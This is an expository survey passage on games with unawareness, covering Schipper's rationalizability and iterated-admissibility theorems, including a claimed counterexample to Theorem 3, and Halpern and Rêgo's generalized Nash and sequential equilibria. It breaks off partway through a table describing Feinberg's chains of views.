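Schipper first applies the lemma separately at each information set. If a strategy has survived k rounds of elimination and is still undominated, then by the lemma some belief makes it rational at every information set that can be reached with it and the others' surviving strategies. At the remaining information sets, the player keeps a belief from the previous round. Conversely, if a belief makes the strategy rational at an information set, the strategy is not strictly dominated there. The same argument covers partial strategies, because a strategy is rational at an information set in a smaller tree exactly when its part for that tree is rational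 there.

The beliefs collected in this way may be inconsistent with each other. In the concert game, Rowena might start out believing that if she stays silent, Colin will go to B with probability 0.9. Once she has stayed silent, she might put the probability at 0.5. Going to B after staying silent is her best choice under either belief, but only her own move happened between the two, so she has learned nothing that could justify the change.

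The second half of the proof corrects such inconsistencies. Schipper starts from the player's earliest information sets in each tree and works forward, replacing each later belief, where possible, with the one that follows by conditioning. In the example, Rowena's belief after silence becomes 0.9.

The strategy remains rational after the repair. Suppose that, at an earlier information set, the player gave positive probability to reaching a later one, and that she could now gain by changing her actions from the later one onwards. The same change would then have raised her expected payoff at the earlier information set, which contradicts the strategy being rational there. If she gave the later information set probability 0, she keeps her old belief there, and the strategy is still rational with it.

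For games with a single tree, the theorem reduces to the one in *Conditional dominance, rationalizability, and game forms* (Shimoji and Watson, 1998). Shimoji and Watson introduced conditional dominance for representations of a game that designate information sets, and proved that repeatedly removing conditionally dominated strategies gives Pearce's solution. Their result also holds for the broader kind of normal-form information set, which Schipper cannot use because it leaves out awareness. Applied to the hiding game's upper table alone, their procedure would give the solution in which Colin knows about M and goes to S.

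Shimoji and Watson's procedure removes dominated strategies in a specific order. Chen and Micali (2012) proved that, in ordinary games, changing this order may leave different strategies but leads to the same endings. By contrast, the order can matter when one removes weakly dominated strategies.

### What the players must believe about one another's rationality

Researchers have separately studied which assumptions about the players' reasoning would lead them to the result of the elimination rounds. For ordinary games, Battigalli and Siniscalchi answered this question in 2002 with the idea of strong belief. A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at every information set that does not contradict it.

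Under common strong belief in rationality, each player strongly believes that the others are rational. She also strongly believes that they are rational and strongly believe the same of their opponents, and so on. Each further assumption corresponds to another round of strong rationalizability. Battigalli and Tebaldi (2019) extended this result to a class of games that may go on forever, with finitely many actions at every stage that does not end the game.

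Guarino (2020), in *An epistemic analysis of dynamic games with unawareness*, provided an epistemic foundation for strong rationalizability when players may be unaware of some moves. He built a structure that contains every coherent infinite hierarchy of beliefs. A hierarchy describes what a player believes, what she believes the others believe, and so on, at each point where she might have to revise her view. Within this structure, strong rationalizability describes what players do if they are rational and there is common strong belief in rationality.

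Including all such hierarchies matters because whether a move contradicts a player's rationality depends on which beliefs the structure contains. In the hiding game, Rowena can rationally tell Colin about M only if she doubts that he is rational. If a model excluded those doubts, telling him would look irrational, and Colin would have no reason to expect her at M afterwards. The same assumptions about rationality can therefore lead to different predictions when the set of beliefs is restricted.

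When everyone moves once and at the same time, nobody observes a move that could force her to revise her beliefs, so ordinary common belief in rationality is enough. Perea (2022), in *Common belief in rationality in games with unawareness*, studies such games by modelling players' beliefs about one another's choices and views, where a view is the set of choices a player is aware of. In the first of his two scenarios, the modeller only limits which views may appear in the players' beliefs. In the second, the modeller also fixes what each player believes about the others' views, what she believes they believe about views, and so on. For each scenario, Perea gives an elimination procedure that finds the choices a player can rationally make with each possible view.

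The simultaneous-move version of the hiding game, in which Rowena cannot tell Colin anything and only she can go to M, shows how the scenarios differ. Suppose the possible views are T, which includes M, and T', which does not. Rowena chooses M if she sees T and B if she sees T'. Colin chooses B if he sees T'. If he sees T, his choice depends on the probability q he gives to her being aware of M. His expected payoff is 3q from S and 1 − q from B, so S is a best reply whenever q is at least 1/4.

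If the modeller only limits the views to T and T', Colin can rationally choose either concert when he sees T. If the modeller also specifies that Colin is certain Rowena sees T, he must choose S. The model of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper is closer to the second case, because its information sets already determine what each player thinks the others are aware of.

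## Cautious players and weakly dominated strategies

Strong rationalizability allows a player to be certain that her opponent will use one particular strategy among those he might rationally use. She may therefore tell him about a move that could ruin her, because she is sure he won't make it. Schipper calls such behaviour imprudent. Prudent rationalizability addresses this by requiring a player to assign some probability to every opponent strategy that has survived elimination so far. In the payoff tables, this means removing weakly dominated strategies as well as strictly dominated ones.

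### A risk with nothing to gain

Pearce's 1984 paper contains a small game that shows the problem. Player 1 can choose a, which ends the game, or b, which lets player 2 choose between c and d:

| | Player 2: c | Player 2: d |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Player 1: b** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 would lose 5 by choosing d, so strong rationalizability removes d in the first round. Player 1 can then be certain that player 2 will choose c, which makes a and b equally good for her, so both survive. But b is never better than a, and it gives her 5 less if player 2 chooses d by mistake. If she assigns d a probability ε > 0, her expected payoff is 5 − 5ε from b and 5 from a, so a is her only prudent choice.

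In a game with unawareness, a could mean keeping quiet and b could mean telling player 2 about d, which he has never thought of. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) find in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* that strong rationalizability permits revelations of this kind in many games, even when the opponent is indifferent. If d also gave player 2 a payoff of 5, he would have no reason to avoid it, but player 1 could still tell him about it, firmly believing that he would choose c.

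Pearce proposed his own remedy, which runs the ordinary procedure to its end, adds one round in which beliefs must give every surviving strategy positive probability, and then repeats the whole sequence. In the small game, the ordinary procedure eliminates d before the cautious round begins, so that round comes too late to eliminate b. Pearce was not satisfied with this remedy.

Heifetz and colleagues think caution is especially natural under unawareness, and point out that "aware" and "wary" share a root. They quote a reviewer who argued that players who have not learned from experience how their opponents behave can hardly rule out any of the opponents' strategies. The reviewer added that an opponent may have reasons that the player is currently unaware of. This second argument fits a player who suspects that she is missing something better than it fits Colin, who suspects nothing, but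 the first applies to both.

### Beliefs that exclude no surviving strategy

Let Pᵢᵏ be the set of player i's strategies that survive round k of the cautious procedure, with Pᵢ⁰ containing all of them. Round k permits these belief systems:

Cᵢᵏ is the set of all bᵢ such that, at every h that some profile in P₋ᵢᵏ⁻¹ allows, bᵢ(h) gives positive probability to exactly those profiles in P₋ᵢᵏ⁻¹ that allow h.

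It then keeps the strategies that such beliefs can justify:

Pᵢᵏ = {sᵢ in Pᵢᵏ⁻¹ : for some bᵢ in Cᵢᵏ, sᵢ is rational at every information set of player i}.

As before, if h lies in a smaller tree, the belief concerns only the parts of the strategies in that tree's partial game. A strategy is prudently rationalizable if it survives every round.

Because beliefs must give positive probability to exactly the opponent's surviving strategies, a strategy eliminated in one round can become a best reply again in a later one. In round one of the small game, player 1 must give d positive probability, which eliminates b. Player 2 drops d in the same round, so in round two player 1 must give d probability zero, and b would again be a best reply. It stays eliminated only because the definition of Pᵢᵏ excludes strategies eliminated in earlier rounds. Strong rationalizability doesn't need this restriction,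 because its set of permitted beliefs can only shrink from one round to the next.

At least one strategy for each player survives in every finite game, but this takes more work to prove than for strong rationalizability. A new round may permit only beliefs that the previous round prohibited, and the best replies to them might already have been eliminated. Heifetz and colleagues approximate such a belief with a sequence of beliefs that the previous round permitted, which give the newly eliminated strategies smaller and smaller probabilities. Each of these beliefs has a best reply among the strategies that survived the previous round. Since there are finitely many strategies, one of them is a best reply to infinitely many beliefs in the sequence. It is also a best reply to the new belief, because expected payoffs vary continuously with beliefs. In the small game, a is the best reply when d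 has probability 1/10, 1/100 and so on, and it is still a best reply when d has probability zero.

### Weak dominance across the tables

Conditional weak dominance changes one line in the definition of conditional strict dominance. With s̃ᵢ again the relevant part of the player's strategy and X one of her normal-form information sets, the mixture σᵢ now only has to satisfy

u(σᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ u(s̃ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

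for every remaining profile s₋ᵢ of the others in X, with a strict inequality for at least one of them. The rule across tables still applies.

Let Wᵢᵏ be the set of player i's full strategies that remain after k rounds of this procedure. Schipper's Theorem 2 states that in every finite dynamic game with unawareness,

Wᵢᵏ = Pᵢᵏ for every k ≥ 1.

The proof follows that of Theorem 1 but uses Lemma 4 of Pearce's paper instead of Lemma 3. By Lemma 4, a strategy is a best reply to some belief that gives every opposing profile positive probability exactly when no mixture weakly dominates it. (Schipper uses the usual test of rationality, while the 2021 paper uses the one that changes a single action at a time.)

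Caution makes no difference in the two main examples. In the hiding game, strict dominance accounts for all the eliminations, and Rowena's three remaining strategies are undominated. In the concert game, Colin can justify either B or S after Rowena's silence without ruling out either of her choices, and Rowena can believe that he will go to B with a probability between 0 and 2/3 or between 2/3 and 1. All three outcomes therefore survive.

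Caution does matter when the hiding game's payoffs apply but Colin knows about M and may only be unable to go there. Strong rationalizability leaves Rowena indifferent, because she expects M–S and gets 2 whether or not she makes M available. A cautious Rowena decides in round two, when Colin's remaining strategies include M–B. Withholding M and going there gives her 4 against M–B and 2 against M–S, while making it available gives her 2 against either, so she withholds it. The only remaining outcome has her at M and Colin at S, with payoffs of 2 and 3.

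### In ordinary games the table is enough

Iterated admissibility repeatedly removes weakly dominated strategies from an ordinary payoff table, deleting all of them at once in each round. It uses no information sets, so the table is all one needs to apply it. Brandenburger and Friedenberg proved in an unpublished paper that in ordinary games with perfect recall, it removes the same strategies in each round as iterated conditional weak dominance.

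One half of the reason is that weak dominance at an information set implies weak dominance in the whole table. Suppose a mixture weakly dominates a player's strategy among the profiles that reach one of her information sets. She can switch to the mixture only when play reaches that set and keep the original strategy elsewhere. The new strategy gives her the same payoff when play doesn't reach the set, and a payoff at least as high, and sometimes higher, when it does. Colin's strategy B–B is an example. Nothing strictly dominates it in the whole table, but M–B weakly dominates it, because M–B gives him the same payoff in the rows where he cannot go to M and a higher payoff in the others. This comparison doesn't depend on what Colin knows.

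The other half is the converse. A player who uses a strategy that is weakly dominated in the whole table must be making a mistake at one of her information sets, because her strategies affect payoffs only through the actions she takes at those sets. In an ordinary game, all those information sets belong to the same tree.

For ordinary games, this supports Kohlberg and Mertens's claim that the normal form contains everything strategically relevant, at least for prudent rationalizability. The solution accounts for what players infer from earlier moves, but one can compute it without knowing the order of the moves.

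### Solving each table separately

With unawareness, there are several tables, and Schipper first considers applying iterated admissibility to each of them on its own. In the hiding game, round one leaves Rowena with strategies that take her to M, and it leaves Colin with M–B and M–S in the upper table:

| **Upper table after round one** | Colin: M–B | Colin: M–S |
|---|---|---|
| **Silence, then M** | 4, 0 | 2, 3 |
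| **Tell, then M** | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |

If Rowena stays silent, M–S gives Colin 3 and M–B gives him 0. If she tells him, both give him 6. M–S therefore weakly dominates M–B, which is eliminated in round two. But M–B is Colin's only strongly rationalizable strategy and his only prudently rationalizable one.

The two tables now lead to different choices for Colin. In the lower one, B strictly dominates S, so Colin goes to B after Rowena's silence. In the upper one, only M–S remains, so he goes to S. The comparison in the upper table relies on Rowena being at M, which Colin could take into account only if he had heard of M.

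The upper table alone gives the solution of the ordinary game, in which Colin knows about M. The game in which he is unaware of M shares this table, apart from duplicate rows, but its prudent outcome is 4 and 0 rather than 2 and 3. A procedure that uses only this table therefore cannot be right about both games.

### Matching the table to the player's awareness

Schipper's revised definition combines the tables, and a table counts for player i if she has an information set in its tree. A strategy is inadmissible for her if, in some table that counts, the part of the strategy belonging to that table is weakly dominated by a mixture of her remaining strategies there. The comparison covers all the remaining profiles in the table, not only those that reach a particular information set. The rule across tables is unchanged.

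This solves the hiding game correctly. The lower table removes M–S in round one, so by round two nothing remains that could dominate M–B.

The restriction on which tables count also matters. Return to the version in which everyone moves at once and Rowena cannot tell Colin about M, but give the lower table the payoffs of the battle of the sexes:

| **T** | Colin: B | Colin: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: B** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
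| **Rowena: S** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Rowena: M** | 4, 0 | 2, 3 |

In the upper table, M is Rowena's best choice, and once only that row is left, S is better for Colin than B. But Colin's only information set is in T', where there is no row for M and both B and S are reasonable choices. The upper table is therefore not used to eliminate his strategies, and both survive.

By Schipper's Theorem 3, iterated admissibility defined in this way leaves the same strategies as prudent rationalizability after every round. A corollary extends Brandenburger and Friedenberg's result by equating iterated admissibility with iterated conditional weak dominance.

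The proof introduces an intermediate procedure with looser restrictions on beliefs. At an information set, a player may still give positive probability to opposing strategies that could not have led there, and she need not update her beliefs consistently. One step uses Pearce's Lemma 4 to match this procedure with iterated admissibility. Another shows that the looser restrictions do not change which strategies survive. If a change of plan at an information set h raises a player's expected payoff conditional on reaching h, it also raises her unconditional expected payoff, because the change affects nothing elsewhere. For the other direction, Schipper combines the beliefs a player holds at her earliest information sets in a tree and assigns a small probability ε to profiles that never give her a move, so that her beliefs cover all the surviving profiles.

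### The concert game contradicts Theorem 3

As printed, the theorem fails in the concert game. Round one removes the strategies in which Colin hears about M but does not go there. Round two removes Rowena's strategies except silence followed by B and telling followed by M. The upper table is then, apart from duplicate rows:

| **Upper table after round two** | Colin: M–B | Colin: M–S |
|---|---|---|
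| **Silence, then B** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Tell, then M** | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |

M–B weakly dominates M–S because it gives Colin 1 instead of 0 if Rowena stays silent, and the same 6 if she tells him about M. The upper table counts for Colin because he has an information set there, {w}, where he has heard about M. Round three therefore removes M–S, and round four removes Rowena's strategies of telling him. The only remaining outcome is meeting at B, as in the game with the car.

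Prudent rationalizability removes neither of Colin's strategies, M–B and M–S. Both choose M at {w}. At {v'}, S is a best reply if he thinks it likely enough that Rowena will go to S, and nothing in T' rules out that belief. Iterated conditional weak dominance also keeps both strategies, because they tie in the telling rows and neither B nor S dominates the other in the lower table.

The gap is in the step that uses Lemma 4. M–S is rational for Colin at {w} because he cannot do better by changing his action there. The proof goes from this to the claim that nothing weakly dominates M–S in the upper table. But M–B differs from M–S only at {v'}, which is in another tree, so the rationality test at {w} does not compare them. In the ordinary game, Colin would also have an information set in T after silence, and the test there would distinguish the two strategies.

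The problem would not arise here if a strategy could be dominated only by strategies that prescribe the same actions in less expressive trees. M–B could then no longer remove M–S from the upper table, and Colin's choice between B and S would depend only on the lower table.

Schipper concludes that under unawareness, iterated admissibility can ignore the information in the tree but not the awareness. The concert game supports the point about awareness more strongly than his definition does, because we have to know which table a player sees when she makes each choice, not just which tables she sees at some point in the game. Theorem 2 is unaffected, because conditional weak dominance evaluates each choice at the information set where the player makes it.

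Heifetz and colleagues defined prudent rationalizability on game trees partly because they did not know how far the case for invariance applies to games with unawareness. The sufficiency of the normal form depends on invariance.

### Does caution only narrow the predictions?

In a game where all players move once and at the same time, every iteratively admissible strategy is rationalizable, so assuming caution can only narrow the predictions. When players move in sequence, an iteratively admissible strategy may not be rationalizable, even if everyone is fully aware.

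Heifetz and colleagues show this with a game in which player 1 chooses between a, b and c. Choosing a ends the game and gives both players 6. Otherwise, player 2, who knows only that she did not choose a, replies with d, e or f. His best reply to b is d, his best reply to c is e, and f is never a best reply. If player 1 chooses b, she gets 10 if he replies f and less than 6 otherwise. If she chooses c, she gets 6 if he replies e and less than 6 otherwise.

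Strong rationalizability eliminates f for player 2 in the first round. Player 1 then has no reason to choose b, but c is as good as a if she is certain that player 2 would play e. If player 2 gets to move, he therefore infers that she chose c and replies with e. The surviving strategies are a and c for player 1 and e for player 2.

A cautious player 1 drops c in round one because its payoff is never higher than a's and might be lower. She can still justify b then by giving f a high probability. If player 2 gets to move, he now infers that she chose b and replies with d. Player 1 drops b in round two, once f is eliminated, so only a and d survive. Strong rationalizability excludes d, player 2's only prudent strategy.

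The courses of play are still nested in this example. Caution leaves only a, while strong rationalizability leaves either a or c followed by e. In May 2009, Heifetz and colleagues stated as a proposition that every outcome of prudently rationalizable strategies is always an outcome of strongly rationalizable ones. They included a proof by induction on the actions that survive each round.

By 2021 Heifetz and colleagues had withdrawn the claim and presented it as a conjecture instead. They still believed the result, but Chen and Micali's work on the order of elimination had made them notice subtleties in the argument, and they wrote that a satisfactory proof "has been eluding us so far".

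Catonini (2024), in *Iterated Admissibility does not Refine Extensive-form Rationalizability*, then showed that iterated admissibility can lead to outcomes that are inconsistent with strong rationalizability. As Schipper notes, this refutes the conjecture because the two cautious procedures coincide. Brandenburger and Friedenberg's theorem is enough to show that they coincide here. Catonini's result concerns ordinary games, which are games with unawareness that have a single tree, so the failure of Theorem 3 in the concert game does not affect the refutation.

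The two procedures can lead to different outcomes because whether player 1 accepts a sure payoff depends on what she thinks would happen if she refused it, and the procedures can differ on player 2's reply. In the game with a, b and c, she is content with a under either reply, but this need not hold in other games.

The difference disappears in large classes of games. Battigalli (1997) proved that strong rationalizability and iterated weak dominance give the same course of play in almost all games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Brandenburger and Friedenberg found a condition on payoffs, "no relevant convexities", under which conditional strict dominance and conditional weak dominance remove the same strategies. The game with a, b and c violates this condition.

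### When an opponent has already been imprudent

When player 2 gets to move in that game, he has to explain why player 1 gave up a sure payoff of 6. Either she was confident in his rationality but incautious, and chose c expecting him to reply e, or she was cautious but not confident in his rationality, and chose b hoping he would foolishly reply f. Prudent rationalizability always selects the second explanation. Heifetz and colleagues find both sensible and doubt that a single correct definition of rationalizability can do justice to both caution and forward induction.

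Their next example is harder to defend. Player 1 can go out, which gives her 10, or go in. If she goes in, player 2 chooses between ℓ, m and r, and after m she moves again:

| What happens after player 1 goes in | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 chooses ℓ | 10 | 5 |
| Player 2 chooses r | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 chooses m, then player 1 chooses L | 10 | 0 |
| Player 2 chooses m, then player 1 chooses R | 0 | 10 |

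Going in is imprudent because player 1 can gain nothing by it and might lose 10. None of her prudent strategies lets player 2 move, so from round two on, the procedure doesn't restrict what he expects her to do later. He may expect R, and m is his best reply to R.

It is strange to expect player 1 to choose R. By going in, she has shown that she is incautious, but not that she would give up 10. Strong rationalizability makes this distinction and leaves player 2 with only ℓ. Pearce's cautious version also excludes m, but it fails in his own small game.

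In Asheim and Perea's (2005) quasi-perfect rationalizability, a player is cautious and assumes that her opponent will act with the highest possible degree of rationality from now on, whatever he has done so far. This would rule out R, and with it m. But she then ignores what his past moves suggest about his plans. In games with perfect information, the concept generically leads to backward induction. That makes it less suitable for games with unawareness, where Colin should ask why Rowena told him about M.

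### Infinitely small probabilities

Strong rationalizability narrows the beliefs that players may hold in each round. Prudent rationalizability, as defined so far, instead replaces them with new ones each round. Heifetz and colleagues left open whether it could also be defined by narrowing beliefs. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, answers this question for ordinary games by allowing infinitely small probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

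In Pearce's small game, player 1 can give d an infinitely small probability ε. She is then practically certain of c, but b is worth 5 − 5ε, which is less than 5. She can keep this belief in every round, so b never becomes a best reply again, and the definition no longer needs a special clause to exclude it.

De Vito says that a player cautiously believes an event E, here a set of her opponents' strategy profiles, if she considers each profile in E infinitely more likely than all the profiles outside E together. She c-strongly believes E if she cautiously believes it at the start and still does as long as the moves she observes are consistent with E. This is the cautious counterpart of Battigalli and Siniscalchi's strong belief, under which she must assign probability 1 to E but may neglect some of its profiles.

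A strategy survives round n if it is a best reply, at every point in the game, to beliefs under which the player c-strongly believes each of the sets that survived rounds 0 to n − 1. Requiring this only for the latest set would not be enough. Suppose an opponent has strategies x, y and z, and that round one removes z and round two removes y. If a player gives x probability 1 − 2ε and gives y and z probability ε each, she cautiously believes that he will use x. But she does not cautiously believe that he will use x or y, because she considers y no more likely than z. If she instead gives y probability ε and z probability ε², she cautiously believes both.

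De Vito's equivalence proof uses the same construction. A strategy that survives n rounds is a best reply to n ordinary beliefs, one for each set of profiles from earlier rounds. He adds these beliefs together, giving full weight to the belief about the latest set and multiplying the others by ε, ε² and so on, from the next most recent set to the earliest. After rescaling, the sum is a single belief that excludes none of the opponent's strategies and ranks them by how long they survived.

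He proves that in every round, his procedure leaves the same strategies as iterated admissibility and as the 2021 definition of prudent rationalizability. He adds that the equivalence with the 2021 definition extends to games with unawareness, but he states and proves his theorems for ordinary games.

The new formulation also shows that cautious players follow their own best rationalization principle, under which a surprised player credits her opponents with the highest degree of cautious rationality that their moves allow. In the game with a, b and c, player 2 prefers b to c as an explanation because b reflects one degree of cautious rationality and c reflects none. In the other example, player 1's caution is already in doubt once she has gone in. The scale has no degree for a player who is incautious but otherwise rational, so player 2 may expect R as well as L.

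De Vito reads the 2021 definition as tacitly making caution transparent, meaning that whatever happens, players keep interpreting one another's moves as cautious if they can. He has not yet derived prudent rationalizability from explicit assumptions about players' beliefs about one another, as Battigalli and Siniscalchi did for strong rationalizability and Guarino did for its extension to unawareness. As a first step, he was working in 2025 on a paper showing that some model contains all the necessary hierarchies of beliefs.

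## Extending Nash equilibrium to players with different views of the game

Rationalizable players can fail to coordinate. In the concert game, Rowena may keep silent and go to B while Colin goes to S, even if the players are cautious. Nash equilibrium excludes such failures in ordinary games by requiring each player's strategy to be a best reply to the strategies the others actually use. This requirement is a problem in games with unawareness, because a player cannot choose a best reply to a strategy she has not conceived of.

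Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, use a game between A and B to show the difficulty of applying Nash equilibrium when players have different views of the game. A can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue. If she continues, B chooses between x, which gives A 2 and B 3, and y, which gives A 0 and B 2. In one Nash equilibrium, A continues and B chooses x. If A is unaware of x, however, she expects 0 from continuing, so she stops. Continuing would be her best reply to B's plan to choose x, but she cannot take that plan into account.

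Several economists and computer scientists have therefore redefined equilibrium so that each player responds only to what she can conceive of. Their definitions differ mainly in how they describe the players' views.

### A separate strategy for each game a player may believe in

Halpern and Rêgo start with an ordinary game tree and build *augmented games* from it. An augmented game also specifies, at every node where a player moves, which complete paths of play she is aware of. It may contain extra chance moves that represent uncertainty about a player's awareness.

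Their model has three parts: a countable set of augmented games, one of which is the modeller's description of what is really going on, and a map F. If play in game Γ has followed the sequence of moves h, then

F(Γ, h) = (Γ', I)

means that the player who moves now believes the game is Γ' and that she is at information set I in it.

In the model of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, information sets lead from one tree to another. Halpern and Rêgo need the separate map F because their information sets contain every sequence of moves after which a player has received the same signals, even sequences she is unaware of. For example, if Bob has never thought of defecting, his information set after Alice's hidden first move still includes the case where she defected. F then specifies which cases he considers possible.

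Conditions on F keep the views coherent. A player cannot believe that anyone is aware of a path she is unaware of, and her view of the game changes only when she becomes aware of more. In the basic version, players also agree on the payoffs, the order of moves and the information sets, as far as they are aware of them.

An ordinary strategy would have to cover discoveries that the player cannot foresee, so Halpern and Rêgo replace it with a collection of *local strategies*, one for each game Γ' that player i at some point believes is being played. In effect, they treat Rowena as a different person in each game she believes she is playing. Once she has discovered a new move, she can't change what she did before, and until then she doesn't consider it possible that she will ever be playing a different game. Her local strategies need not resemble each other, since a discovery may change her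 plans completely.

Let σ be a collection of local strategies for all the players, and let U(i, Γ', σ) be player i's expected payoff in Γ' when everyone who moves there follows the local strategy for the game they believe in at that moment. Then σ is a *generalized Nash equilibrium* if, for every player i and every game Γ' that i believes in at some point,

U(i, Γ', σ) ≥ U(i, Γ', σ*)

for every σ* that differs from σ only in player i's local strategy for Γ'. In an ordinary game, where everyone always believes in the same game, this is the definition of Nash equilibrium.

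### The definition applied to a simultaneous choice of concerts

Take again the simultaneous version of the concert game, in which Rowena cannot tell Colin about M but can go there herself:

| **Modeller's game, Γᵐ** | Colin: B | Colin: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: B** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Rowena: S** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Rowena: M** | 4, 0 | 2, 3 |

Colin is unaware of M, so he believes the game is Γᶜ, which has only the top two rows. The model allows only one player to move at a time, so we can have Rowena move first and Colin move without seeing her choice.

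Under F, when the game is Γᵐ, Rowena believes it is Γᵐ and Colin believes it is Γᶜ. When the game is Γᶜ, both believe it is Γᶜ. So only three local strategies are needed, one for Rowena in each game and one for Colin in Γᶜ. Colin needs none for Γᵐ because he never believes he is playing it.

Each local strategy must be a best reply in its own game:

- In Γᵐ, Rowena gets the most from M whatever Colin does, so she chooses M.
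- In Γᶜ, the imagined Rowena and Colin must reply to each other. They therefore play one of the three Nash equilibria of the battle of the sexes.

This gives three generalized Nash equilibria, and the real Rowena goes to M in all of them:

| What Colin and the imagined Rowena do in Γᶜ | Rowena's actual payoff | Colin's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to B | 4 | 0 |
| Both go to S | 2 | 3 |
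| The mixed equilibrium, where Colin goes to B with probability 1/4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

If Colin were aware of M, only the second outcome would be an equilibrium, because S is his best reply to M. Since he is unaware of it, he may go to B, expecting to meet Rowena there. Equilibrium requires him to be right about what Rowena does in his view of the game, but not about what she actually does.

The same definition covers players who are unsure what others are aware of. In the game with x and y, suppose A and B are both aware of everything, but A assigns probability p to B being unaware of x. In her game, a chance move first determines whether he is aware of it. If an aware B would choose x, continuing is worth 2(1 − p) to her and stopping is worth 1. She therefore continues if p is below 1/2. If p is above 1/2, she stops and both get 1, although B would have chosen x.

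Another equilibrium exists for every value of p. In it, B would choose y even though he is aware of x, so A stops. Planning to choose y doesn't lower B's payoff because he never has to make the choice. Generalized Nash equilibrium has this weakness in common with ordinary Nash equilibrium.

### Gluing the games together

To prove that a generalized Nash equilibrium always exists, Halpern and Rêgo combine all the augmented games into one ordinary game:

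1. They remove from each game any continuation that would require a player to make a move she is unaware of.
2. An opening chance move selects one of the games. Game Γ' has probability ν(Γ'), which must be positive. This is possible because the set of games is countable.
3. Each pair (i, Γ'), where player i believes in Γ' at some point, becomes a separate player.
4. This player has a single information set for all the nodes, in whichever game, at which i has the same view (Γ', I).
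5. She receives i's payoff if chance has selected Γ', and 0 if it has selected any other game.

In the example, chance selects Γᵐ or Γᶜ, and the glued game has three players. Colin moves in both parts without knowing which he is in. But his payoff in the Γᵐ part is always 0, so he chooses as if he were certain that he is in Γᶜ. The Rowena who is aware of M moves only in the Γᵐ part.

In general, the expected payoff of player (i, Γ') in the glued game is ν(Γ') × U(i, Γ', σ). Because ν(Γ') is positive, a change of strategy raises her payoff in the glued game exactly when it raises i's payoff in Γ'. The Nash equilibria of the glued game therefore correspond one-to-one to the generalized Nash equilibria of the original game, whatever positive probabilities we choose.

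If there are finitely many games, Nash's theorem now guarantees an equilibrium. Infinitely many games can give infinitely many players, and a game with infinitely many players may have no equilibrium. But here each player has finitely many strategies, and her payoff depends on only finitely many other players. Halpern and Rêgo use a theorem by Hannu Salonen to show that an equilibrium exists under these conditions.

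### Why the match fails for sequential equilibrium

Game theorists often rule out threats like B's choice of y by requiring sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. A sequential equilibrium consists of the players' strategies and their beliefs about where they are in each information set. Each player's strategy must be optimal given her beliefs, even at information sets that the strategies never reach. Her beliefs there must be the limit of those she would hold if players made each move outside their strategies with some small probability, as these probabilities shrink to zero.

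In *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Rêgo and Halpern (2007) argue that unawareness makes a refinement that rules out implausible threats more urgent. In an ordinary game, one can defend such a threat by imagining that the player has programmed a computer to play for her and then left. But a player who may discover new moves has to come back and rewrite the program, so she can also withdraw the threat.

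Their *generalized sequential equilibrium* applies the usual requirements within each game that a player believes in. In one of their examples, player 1 plays L because she wrongly thinks that player 2 is unaware of it and will therefore choose r. Player 2 is aware of L and of her mistake, so he chooses l, and she gets −10 while he gets −1. If he could have shown her what he knew, she would have made a different move and each would have got 1.

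The gluing argument no longer proves existence here. Rêgo and Halpern show this with a prisoner's dilemma in which A moves first and can also escape. Escaping ends the game and is her best option. Both players are aware of everything, but A is unsure whether B knows that she can escape. B believes they are playing a game Γ* in which everyone's awareness is common knowledge. In Γ* he expects A to escape, so he does not expect to move.

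If he has to move, defecting is better for him than cooperating, whatever A has done. But in the glued game, his information set also contains nodes from A's game and the modeller's game. He reaches all these nodes with probability zero, so in a sequential equilibrium he can be certain that chance selected A's game. His payoff there is always 0, so cooperating is as good as defecting. The glued game therefore has a sequential equilibrium in which he cooperates, although no sensible player would do so in Γ*.

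Nash equilibrium avoids the problem because it places no requirements on moves that have probability zero, either in the glued game or in the original.

Rêgo and Halpern repair the argument by listing the nodes in each information set that the player really considers possible, and letting beliefs give positive probability only to these nodes. They call the result *conditional sequential equilibrium*, prove that it exists in the glued game, and show that it matches generalized sequential equilibrium one to one. They also prove that its strategies form part of an ordinary sequential equilibrium, possibly with different beliefs. However, the glued game can also have ordinary sequential equilibria whose strategies are not part of any conditional sequential equilibrium.

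### How an equilibrium can allow a missed meeting

The modeller is free to include several augmented games with the same tree, and this affects how much generalized Nash equilibrium rules out. Take the plain two-concert game, with Rowena and Colin both aware of everything, and add four copies of it. In reality, Rowena believes in copy 1 and Colin believes in copy 3. Within the copies, they believe the following:

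| | Rowena believes in | Colin believes in | Both players' choice for the games they believe in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies 1 and 2** | copy 1 | copy 2 | B |
| **Copies 3 and 4** | copy 4 | copy 3 | S |

Rowena goes to B because the Colin of copy 2 goes there, and Colin goes to S because the Rowena of copy 4 goes there. Every local strategy is a best reply, so this is a generalized Nash equilibrium, even though the two miss each other in reality.

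Rêgo and Halpern prove a general version of this for games in which all players move once, simultaneously. The strategies in a pure strategy profile are all rationalizable if and only if some game with awareness based on the original game has a pure generalized Nash equilibrium in which the players use that profile in the modeller's game. They conclude that when the game is not common knowledge, the distinction between responding to one's beliefs and responding to what others actually do becomes less clear.

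Equilibrium play is also harder to justify when players have different views of the game. Rêgo and Halpern point out that if an equilibrium is unique, a player can still work out the part of it that she is aware of. But they accept that players cannot simply learn an equilibrium by playing the game repeatedly, since repetition may make them aware of new moves. *Self-confirming Games* (2017) makes this objection central.

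### Chains of views

In *Games with Unawareness*, Yossi Feinberg describes the players' views explicitly by assigning an ordinary game to every chain of players. The chain "Alice" stands for how Alice sees the game, "Alice–Bob" for how she thinks Bob sees it, and so on. The empty chain stands for the modeller's description.

In his example of two players who both know all three of each other's actions, Alice wrongly thinks that Bob is unaware of her action a3. The chains look like this:

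| Chain | Table |
|---|---|
| Empty, Alice, Bob, Bob–Alice | All of Alice's actions |
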